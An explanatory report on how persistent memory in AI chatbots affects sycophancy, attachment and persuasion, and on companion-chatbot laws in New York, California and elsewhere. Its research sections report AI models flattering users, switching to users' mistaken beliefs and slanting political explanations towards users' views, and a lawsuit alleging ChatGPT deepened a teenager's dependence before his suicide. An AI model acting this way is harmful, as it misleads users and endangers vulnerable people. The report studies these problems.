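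*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with most of what is needed to test whether memory makes an AI more persuasive. About a thousand people debated British policy with an AI on weekdays for four weeks. The AI argued in favour of each policy, a random half of the participants had a version with memory, and the researchers recorded opinions before and after each debate. The main results concern attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI, so researchers should still compare how much opinions shifted with and without memory.

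Nobody seems to have shown yet whether months of memory make an AI much more persuasive. The small effect of personal details is a reason to doubt it, but a weak one, because the details were so limited.

AI can be very persuasive even without memory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A regulator who wanted to limit persuasion would do better to examine what a company trains and instructs its system to do than whether the system remembers people.

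### How a remembered opinion becomes a wrong answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It doesn't require memory. If someone writes "I'm sure this is right, isn't it?", many models will lean towards yes. With memory, a model can do the same even when the user asks a neutral question.

Since the prompt includes saved notes, the model may treat a mistaken belief in one of them as evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether the Great Wall of China can be seen from space. The question is neutral, but a saved note records that the user's school taught them it can. The user may have forgotten mentioning this, and so has no reason to suspect that it affected the answer. The same note can distort later answers until someone deletes it.

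The researchers tested this by asking three models the same factual questions with and without a remembered user remark that pointed to a wrong answer. The remark made all three less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest drop, from 56% of questions correct to 40%, and the share of its answers that followed the user's mistake rose from 24% to 52%.

Memory should sometimes affect an answer. MemSyco-Bench has five kinds of task. In three, the model should not let a memory determine its answer, for example when a user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than a rival. In the other two, it should use the memory, which can mean using a newer preference in place of an old one. A model that ignored every memory would do well on the first three and fail the others.

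### PersistBench and its selected samples

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each pairing a new question with a set of memories about an invented user. Of these, 200 test for leakage between topics, where a memory about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. Another 200 test for sycophancy, and the remaining 100 test whether the model uses relevant memories.

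The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with 4% and 59%. Three models failed every sycophancy sample.

These figures don't mean that an assistant with memory flatters its user 97% of the time. The researchers went looking for samples that cause failures:

1. A model wrote an initial set of memories and a question.
2. The software generated variations, for instance by making a belief stronger or rephrasing the question.
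3. Three other models answered each version, and a judge model scored how badly they failed.
4. The search concentrated on the variations that produced the worst failures.
5. The best candidates then went through a further test on three models, which removed many that didn't cause failures widely enough.
6. People discarded the samples that seemed unnatural or missed the point of the test.

For leakage, this process reduced 875 candidates to 200. Because it selects cases where other models have already failed, the test is a good way to compare models, but it reveals very little about how often they fail in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues claim that their sycophancy samples approximate the risk in real products, which is hard to accept given how they chose them.

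The scoring is also strict, because each model answered three times and failed the sample if any answer was bad. If only the first answer counts, the median failure rate falls to 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy.

As a control, the researchers reran all 200 sycophancy samples without the memories on five models, including the most and least sycophantic. These models still failed about 30% of the time on average. Memory therefore caused most of the failures in these samples, while the rest would probably have happened anyway. The 30% figure may be slightly too high, because the judge could still see the memories and may have marked an answer as flattering when it only happened to match a belief.

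The search favoured questions where responses went wrong with memory on, so the gap between memory on and memory off should also be larger in this set than in everyday use.

In another control, Pulipaka and colleagues kept the questions but gave each invented user someone else's memories. Sycophancy failure rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. The problem therefore depends on what the memories contain and how they relate to the question, not just on their presence in the prompt.

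That makes the problem hard to filter out. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely matched the question, the strictest setting reduced leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. That setting would very likely have blocked the memory of the user's peanut allergy when the user asked for a noodle dish.

### Tests with real users' conversations

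To get closer to ordinary use, researchers need memories that weren't designed to cause problems. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected such memories from 38 American college students, who used the researchers' chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 queries, on topics from statistics homework to recipes.

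The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided the person was in the wrong in all ten cases. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that software had extracted from that history.

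| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

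This is stronger evidence about real memories than PersistBench, but the sample is small and contains only students. The students also didn't come up with the advice requests themselves, and people rarely ask a chatbot ten questions in a row about whether they were wrong.

Unlike the full history, the memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, part of the increase is due to a sentence in the prompt that a developer could easily rewrite. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable when its context contained unrelated conversations with no information about the user, so a long prompt alone can have an effect.

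The students also compared two models' explanations of political topics, written with and without their conversation history. With the history, the explanations matched a student's politics more closely only when the model could work out what those politics were, and the increase was then about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This kind of agreement is worrying because it can go unnoticed. A conservative and a liberal could each ask about immigration policy, receive different answers, and each think their answer was neutral.

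### Full history against extracted notes

Oddly, the students found that for three of the models, a short profile did more damage than the whole conversation it came from. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Writer, investigated why in *Recalling Too Well*.

Their benchmark, MIST, starts with 598 questions about science, medicine and morality that have agreed answers. For each one, they simulated an earlier conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They then asked the question again, giving the model either the full conversation or notes extracted from it by one of three commercial memory products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. Their measure of sycophancy is

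S = P(a = w | a₀ = c)

where a₀ is the model's answer without any earlier conversation, c is the correct answer, a is its answer after the conversation, and w is the wrong answer that the user's misconception supports. In words, S is the share of originally correct answers that switch to the user's mistake. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
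|---|---|---|
| Full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

This is likely because extraction keeps the user's opinion but drops the assistant's argument against it. Suppose a user claims that it's fine to read a partner's messages, and the assistant explains why it isn't. The full conversation contains both sides, but a memory product that records only facts about the user may save "believes that reading a partner's messages is acceptable" without the assistant's objection.

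Several results support this explanation. Zep's notes, which seem to keep some of the assistant's side, produced less sycophancy when the assistant had pushed back than when it had been supportive. With Mem0, the assistant's response made almost no difference. But when users admitted their mistake in the original conversation, sycophancy with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%, because the admission was part of what the user had said.

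The wording around the notes also affects sycophancy. When the researchers presented the same chat text as "memories" instead of with a minimal prompt, sycophancy on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%.

Much of the problem can be fixed. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extraction with a summary that recorded what both the user and the assistant had said. Sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly. They attribute the problem to how current products extract memories, not to persistent memory itself.

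That conclusion is a little too strong. With MemSyco-Bench, Xiang and colleagues found that giving the small model Qwen3-8B the full earlier dialogue increased sycophancy on factual questions from 27% to 45%. A full record therefore isn't safe for every model, and GPT-5.2 may just be better at weighing an old argument. The conversations in MIST are also short, and each centres on a mistake, whereas a real history contains thousands of harmless remarks.

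Even so, a rule triggered by memory alone would treat the two designs alike, because keeping the full conversation and keeping three short notes both count as cross-session state. The full conversation stores far more about the user, yet for GPT-5.2 it led to one-seventh as much sycophancy on moral questions as the notes from Mem0. A rule that pushed companies to store as little as possible could therefore favour the more sycophantic design.

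Memory can also correct a model. When the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, notes from Mem0 led the model to switch to the correct answer on 87% of the moral questions. But the model follows the user either way, so this helps only if the user was right, which the software usually cannot check.

### Whether memory makes people attached

The argument that memory creates attachment comes from research on human relationships. People tend to grow closer as they tell each other more, and being remembered is a large part of feeling known. A chatbot needs memory across sessions to sustain this process, and it seems to care when it asks how a user's job interview went.

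In the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence. But people chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. The trial also didn't compare ChatGPT with and without memory, so it can't show that memory contributed.

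Two later trials did vary memory. In the larger one, by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half used a version that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half used one that started afresh each time. The researchers also made the AI warmer or colder by adjusting its internal calculations. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the relationship.

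People noticed the memory, rating how much the AI seemed to remember them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory had no measurable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the AI, or on their emotional and social health after a month. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool (by 3 points out of 100) and slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points). The researchers also mention improvements in some measures of the relationship, but describe memory's effects as mostly null.

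Warmth had a much larger effect. Warmer versions moved people 14 points further towards seeing the AI as a friend than colder versions did, and left them 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. For every 23 people who had a warm version, about one extra person wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependency. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was about one extra person for every 11.

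Warmth can make an AI seem personalised even without memory. People whose AI had no memory rated the warm versions as 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. A company could therefore build a companion that makes users feel known without storing anything they say, and a rule triggered by memory would not cover it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial by Google DeepMind, had similar results. Each day, 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. One group's AI received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. People felt closer to the AI as the days passed, about equally in all three groups. The average closeness score was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without.

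Memory may have affected people's behaviour. In a test at the end, people whose AI had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. The rate at which they revealed personal information also grew faster, but they didn't report that their conversations had become more intimate. If that is right, memory could lead people to disclose more than they realise. But these results were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some could be flukes.

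Other results suggest the opposite. People in the memory group were less likely than the control group to say it's acceptable to seek advice or care from a chatbot. After the first session, when the AI had nothing to remember yet, they also reported being less likely to take its advice. The researchers think the instruction to personalise may have caused this early difference, another sign that studies of "memory" often test the instructions that come with it.

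Google has an interest in finding that memory is harmless, since Gemini's memory is on by default in several countries. However, Akbulut and colleagues registered their main tests in advance, and researchers mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion on the central point in the earlier trial.

The bigger limitation is that the trials were short. The AI's memory covered at most 80 minutes of conversation by the end of the Google trial, and a little over three hours in the four-week trial. A person who talks to a companion every evening passes that in a week or two and may continue for years. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for 14 days as they used a companion agent with cross-session memory, and found no reliable trend in how often they used it each day. This is mildly reassuring, although two weeks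 is also a short period.

The two large trials also could not show whether memory makes people stay, because participants were paid to come back. People may also find it hard to leave for reasons unrelated to affection. Someone who has spent a year teaching an assistant about their job and their health loses that work by switching. Tools that copy saved facts to a rival, such as Anthropic's import feature, should reduce the loss, but a profile stored as numbers is much harder to move. None of these experiments measured this loss, though it seems real.

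### What memory has been shown to cause

Researchers can attribute a result to memory only if they changed the memory and kept the rest of the system the same. The evidence is uneven by that standard.

| Possible effect | Has an experiment shown that memory causes it? |
|---|---|
| Repeating a user's mistaken beliefs | Yes, in many models; how often it happens in ordinary use is unknown |
| Excusing a user's bad behaviour | Yes in some models, though instructions to personalise may explain part of it |
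| Making an AI seem more like a friend | Yes, but only slightly |
| Leading people to disclose more or accept more suggestions | Possibly; the results are exploratory |
| Increasing closeness or harming well-being | No, in trials of five days and four weeks |
| Changing people's minds more effectively | Not tested over months; a few personal details add little |
| Stopping people from switching to another product | Not tested |

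The effects may also combine. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict and, over time, less satisfied with human company. If memory makes an assistant more sycophantic, and sycophancy damages relationships, memory could do harm indirectly without making anyone feel closer to the AI. Researchers have tested these two effects separately, but they would need to test them together, ideally with a product's real memory system and for at least several months.

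Averages can also hide rare harms. Suppose memory caused serious dependence in one user out of every thousand. A trial with a thousand people in the memory group would include about one such case, which researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. If a product had a hundred million users, a hundred thousand of them would be affected. The trials so far are good evidence against a large effect on most adults, but they provide almost no evidence about whether memory severely affects a few.

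## Companion chatbot laws that refer to memory

Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, and a few of these laws refer to memory. New York's 2025 law includes memory in its definition of an AI companion, so it doesn't cover chatbots that remember nothing. The state's 2026 law covers chatbots with or without memory, and restricts how they use what they remember about children and about anyone whose age the company hasn't checked.

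More such laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### New York's 2025 definition

The 2025 law is Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, in force since 5 November 2025 according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

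1. It keeps information from earlier interactions or sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to continue.
2. It asks questions about emotions that the user didn't prompt.
3. It keeps up a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

The law excludes customer service bots, tools that businesses use internally, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. In symbols

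C = R and Q and D and not X

where C means that the product is an AI companion, R that it retains information, Q that it asks the emotional questions, D that it keeps up the personal dialogue, and X that an exclusion applies. If R is false, C is false, however intimate the conversations are.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), available in full from AGORA, places light duties on operators. They need a reasonable protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also notify users, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

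Neither duty has much to do with memory. Someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot needs the crisis line whether or not the chatbot will remember the conversation. Yet a company that removed its companion's memory could legally drop the crisis protocol too. Few companies would want to defend that decision in court, but it is a strange exemption for a safety law to offer.

The exclusion for efficiency tools is probably a bigger gap. Even if a general assistant remembers a user's divorce and asks how they are coping, its provider can argue that the product is mainly for work and research. The memory condition also excludes stateless companions that seem personal because of their warm manner, like some versions Kirk and colleagues tested.

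### The 2026 restriction on using memory

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It adds Article 48 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The definition doesn't include memory, so a stateless chatbot counts. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a general-purpose assistant can count too.

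The law then lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. Brinsa reports that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, asking unsolicited emotional questions helped to define a companion in 2025 and is now on the list of things a chatbot can't do with a minor. New York has made the same change with memory, which was one of several conditions that triggered regulation and is now a regulated feature.

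The memory clause applies when a chatbot uses certain information during an interaction. The information must concern the user's mental or physical health, well-being or personal matters, and the chatbot must have got it from the user. Its use is off limits if

t > 12 or s = 1

where t is the number of hours since the user provided the information, and s is 1 if the user provided it in an earlier session and 0 otherwise.

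Under New York's twelve-hour limit, a chatbot can't use what a child told it the day before, even if the child never closed the chat. The EU KIDS Act proposal may allow that use while the chat stays open.

But this also extends the restriction to the context window, which isn't persistent memory, strictly speaking. Suppose a 15-year-old reopens yesterday's conversation, which includes a message about a panic attack. The teenager can still read the message, but the chatbot isn't allowed to use it. To comply, the operator has to remove the personal parts of the old conversation before sending the rest to the model. Software will make mistakes about which parts are personal, so a cautious operator may drop everything older than twelve hours, including schoolwork such as a half-finished history essay.

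The law doesn't define "matters personal to the user". The divorce of a user's parents must qualify, a pupil's trouble with fractions might, and a favourite band probably shouldn't. The condition that the information came from the user is also unclear. If a parent enters an allergy in the account settings, the chatbot arguably got that information from the parent and could use it. An inferred trait such as "anxious about money" is harder to classify, because the software produced it from what the user typed. A court would probably treat it as information from the user, since otherwise an operator could escape the rule by paraphrasing.

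### Storing is still allowed

Supporters have described the clause as stricter than it is. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, lists both storing and using such data. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* describes the bill as stopping companies from retaining minors' data.

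The text restricts only use, and only during an interaction with the chatbot. An operator can store a child's disclosures for years without breaking this clause, although privacy law may limit such storage. The clause also stops applying once the user turns 18 and passes an age check. If someone told a chatbot about an eating disorder at 14, it could bring the subject up four years later. A rule that prevented storage would protect against this and, unlike a restriction on use, against leaks.

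### Users who haven't shown their age

Article 48 protects minors, but its default restrictions apply to every user. An operator can offer the restricted features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an accepted method to determine this. A covered minor is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the provisions the same way.

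Not knowing a user's age is therefore no defense. A 45-year-old who skips the age check gets the version designed for children, and has to mention their diabetes again in each new session. Ticking an "over 18" box doesn't help, because operators can take users' word about their age only when they say they are minors. Operators must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check right after using it, unless another law requires them to keep it.

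Some adults will refuse the age check for good reasons, such as not wanting to prove who they are to a company that also holds their most private conversations. A law about children then limits memory for these adults too.

Article 48 exempts operators that offer a chatbot solely for customer service, solely for efficiency, research or technical help, or solely for a business's internal use. In the first two cases, the chatbot must also be unable to respond on other topics. This is much stricter than Article 47, which excludes a product designed and marketed mainly for such work even if it can discuss other things. A general work assistant doesn't qualify under Article 48 because it will discuss a break-up if the user brings it up.

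A maths tutor that can discuss only maths might qualify for the exemption, if tutoring counts as research or technical assistance. Under a literal reading, though, the tutor would lose its exemption if it could respond to a pupil who typed that they wanted to die. Legislators can't have wanted a tutor that ignores such a message. A court would probably avoid that reading, but a developer still has to decide what the tutor should do.

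### Penalties and proof

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, refunds, the operator's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. According to Brinsa, the Forum is also unsure whether a single unexpected response could make an operator liable, because the law refers to what a feature does "at any point" in an interaction.

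That uncertainty is more worrying for flattery than for memory. Flattery comes from the model's behavior, and no developer can guarantee that a model will never flatter anyone. Memory mostly comes from text that the software adds to the prompt, so an operator can leave it out. Investigators can also check compliance easily by posing as a child, mentioning asthma, and then asking for advice about a long run in a new session. If the chatbot brings up the asthma unprompted, that is strong evidence of a violation.

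The law also applies to companies that the compute thresholds don't cover. It has no minimum for training compute or revenue, and it places the duty on whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A small company that builds a companion on someone else's model is therefore responsible for how the companion uses stored memories.

### The allergy a chatbot can't mention

The best-known objection to the memory clause is an example from the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, which Brinsa lists as *Back in the Chat*. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child. The clause works out as follows:

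| When the child asks about the candy bar | Can the chatbot use the allergy? |
|---|---|
| An hour later, in the same session | Yes |
| An hour later, in a new session | No |
| The next day, in the same session | No |
| The next day, after mentioning the allergy again | Yes |

The law does not define "session", which could mean a visit to the app, a login or a conversation thread that the child can reopen for weeks. The definition matters only for gaps of up to twelve hours, because the law bars the chatbot from using anything older under every definition. If a child mentions the allergy at breakfast and asks about the candy bar after school, whether the chatbot can use the allergy to warn the child depends on what counts as a session.

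The example is a fair criticism, but operators can work around the problem. Like a careful stranger, a chatbot that knows nothing about a child could ask about allergies whenever the child asks about food, or point out that the candy bar contains peanuts. A child who thinks the chatbot remembers might still not bother to answer, so the operator should make it very clear that it doesn't.

A mental health example is harder to get around. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that they want to die. On Tuesday, in a new session, they ask for help with a goodbye letter to a friend. Without Monday's message, this looks like a letter for a friend who is moving away. If the chatbot helps, it may have facilitated a suicide, which the law also lists as an unsafe feature. If it responds differently because of Monday's message, it has used health information from an earlier session. The memory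 clause has no exception for safety, unlike the equivalent article in the EU KIDS Act proposal.

Other states have gone in nearly the opposite direction. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that crisis protocols in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon must include a way to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires further intervention if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to help. A chatbot can detect repetition within one conversation without persistent memory, but it must retain some information between sessions to detect that someone has mentioned suicide on four evenings in a row. A company that operates in both Oregon and New York may have to build two versions of its crisis system.

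New York's attorney general can make rules to carry out the law and could use them to define a session. It is less clear that a rule could add a safety exception that the legislature left out.

### What supporters and opponents argue

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the law. Gonzalez developed it with Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, and with the office of Attorney General Letitia James, which will enforce it.

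Supporters of these laws focus mostly on relationships. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet for legislators, argues that chatbots simulate intimacy through emotional mirroring, constant validation and permanent availability, and that the resulting attachment can displace real friendships. It cites a finding that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions by 2025 and over half used them regularly. As a reason to cover general assistants too, it says that children who start with homework and move on to personal problems are more likely to treat the responses as advice from a trusted friend.

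The fact sheet lists data retention as one way chatbots simulate companionship, but gives no separate evidence for it. The trials comparing chatbots with and without memory found little or no effect on closeness, though they involved adults and lasted a month at most. Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody should run a three-year trial on 12-year-olds to find out whether memory affects them. But the clause has safety drawbacks of its own, which weaken this argument from caution.

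The clause changed little during the legislative process. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), contained the same limits in January. It would also have let injured people sue, with a presumption that the chatbot had contributed to the harm if it had encouraged the conduct. Another provision would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors. Legislators dropped both provisions and added the exemption for research and technical tools.

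Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants, and says the law's vague wording raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Justine Gluck, who analyses AI policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, makes a milder criticism of the law's vagueness in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), saying it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

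The objection about homework is weaker than it sounds when applied to memory, because a coding assistant that remembers a pupil's program isn't using information about their health or private life. But companies tend to respond to vague rules by switching off more than they have to, and a tutoring chatbot is less useful if it retains nothing from one day to the next.

The First Amendment objection may apply to the memory clause even though the clause restricts the use of data, not what a chatbot can express. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing, and treated it as a restriction on speech. New York's aim of protecting children would help its defense, but the state would also have to explain why the same limits apply to adults whose age hasn't been checked.

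### Definitions in other states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues find that most of these laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" (quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*, 2026). The definition doesn't mention memory, though a hasty reader might assume that a relationship requires it.

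A company with a stateless companion could argue that its product does not sustain a relationship, because each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. Google DeepMind's five-day trial is evidence against this. People grew about as close to an AI without memory as to one with it, which suggests that the user can sustain the relationship alone. "Interactions" is also a looser word than "sessions" and might include several exchanges in one evening. California's definition therefore probably covers some stateless products that New York's Article 47 does not, though a regulator might need to argue for that reading first.

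Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply more broadly, to chatbots that simulate "human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, whether or not they have memory or a relationship with the user.

| Law | What brings a chatbot within the law | Role of memory |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | A simulated relationship that meets three joint conditions | A necessary condition |
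| New York, Article 48 | Ongoing, adaptive responses | No role in coverage; the law restricts its use |
| California, SB 243 | Human-like responses that can meet social needs, with a relationship across interactions | Suggested, but probably not necessary |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Simulated human conversation | None in the definition |

The broad definitions cover many chatbots that nobody would confide in, so nearly all the state laws make exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions. That approach seems sensible for a law whose main duties are to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to a crisis. Every conversational product can meet those duties, so using memory to exclude some products would achieve little.

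*AI Chatbot Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, distinguishes California's "disclosure-first" approach in SB 243 from New York's "use-restriction" approach in the bill that became Article 48. California has since gone well beyond disclosure. In 2026, New York also banned companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

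### California's parental switch

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second law on the subject, SB 1119, in September 2026. It requires operators to assess risks to children, take reasonable measures against harmful behaviour and submit to independent audits.

The late-June amended version that the Assembly's privacy committee considered on 1 July dealt with memory more directly than most laws in force. It defined "persistent conversational memory" as a chatbot's use of information or analysis from earlier conversations in later ones. The European Commission's KIDS Act proposal uses very similar wording, and the Californian definition should likewise cover inferred profiles.

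Under the June text, a child's account would start in "ephemeral mode", in which the operator must, within 48 hours, permanently delete the conversation history and anything personal the child typed. Only a parent could change this, by consenting to persistent memory. Parents could also control how much the chatbot uses it.

The June text differs from New York's rule in two ways. It would have made the operator delete the information, while New York lets the operator keep it but not use it. It would also have let parents turn memory on, which New York's rule does not. A competing New York bill that would have let parents override its protections failed in 2026, according to Public Citizen. In the candy bar case, a Californian parent could have turned memory on so that the chatbot would know about the allergy. A parent in New York can't, though entering the allergy themselves might work.

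Many parents will give consent without reading anything, and a teenager may have good reasons for not wanting a parent to decide whether a chatbot remembers what the teenager said about that parent. Still, a family is better placed than a legislature to know that one child has a dangerous allergy and another is becoming too attached to a chatbot.

The June text would also have limited a child to one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed the settings. The one-hour limit would have served the same purpose as New York's twelve-hour limit and been easier for a child to understand.

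The Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0, but industry groups objected. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the obligations overly prescriptive and burdensome, TechNet complained of overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Supporters such as Children Now and Encode wanted a stronger bill.

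The June text set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike New York's Article 48, it also let children who suffered actual harm, or parents on their behalf, sue the operator.

### China's draft and the bill in Congress

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in December 2025 on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have let users delete their chat history, let guardians request the deletion of a child's, and required separate consent before a company trained models on users' interactions. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These provisions covered specific features, but the draft would have required a security assessment mainly because of a service's size, such as one million registered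 users or 100,000 monthly active users, and not because it stored memories of users.

In the US Congress, the House Energy and Commerce Committee has approved the KIDS Act, a package unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, one part of it, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, would create a federal standard requiring disclosures, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards. None of these requirements depends on memory. ABC News reported in late October that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

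### Memory as an alleged design defect

People who believe a chatbot harmed their family can sue the developer under product liability law without a specific law on memory, and argue that memory was part of a dangerous design. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes a wave of wrongful-death and product-liability suits against chatbot providers.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a San Francisco court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Their complaint lists persistent memory among the features that OpenAI allegedly designed to make users psychologically dependent, along with human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. It also alleges that ChatGPT accumulated intimate details about Adam in its memory and used them to deepen the relationship.

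The parents also allege in the complaint that OpenAI's systems held ample evidence of Adam's age and distress and failed to act on it. Both allegations can be true, because a company can use what it knows about someone to hold their attention and still ignore it when they are in danger. But the first is a reason for a teenager's chatbot to remember less, as New York's Article 48 requires, while the second is a reason for it to remember warning signs and respond to them, which Article 48 makes difficult.

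OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT that violated its terms, and said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help.

Alleging that memory is a defect has some advantages for plaintiffs. California courts can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and one factor they consider is whether a safer design was feasible. A safer design was clearly feasible for memory, because ChatGPT already had a setting to turn it off. It is much harder to specify a safer version of a model's personality. Plaintiffs would also have to show that the defect contributed to the harm. Experiments so far support a claim that memory can make a chatbot more agreeable, but not a general claim that memory makes people attached. However, a jury would be deciding about one teenager's chat logs rather than an average.

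A ruling in a lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI suggests that courts may apply product liability law to a chatbot's memory. Megan Garcia sued the company after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A memory store looks much more like design than expression. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

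## How memory affects safety testing and oversight

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves dangerously, usually with no saved memories or with a few that the testers made up. Months later, someone may be using the same model with hundreds of saved notes about their health and family, and an agent may be working from a folder of files it wrote itself. If this accumulated material changes what the system does, the test results may not apply to the system people are using.

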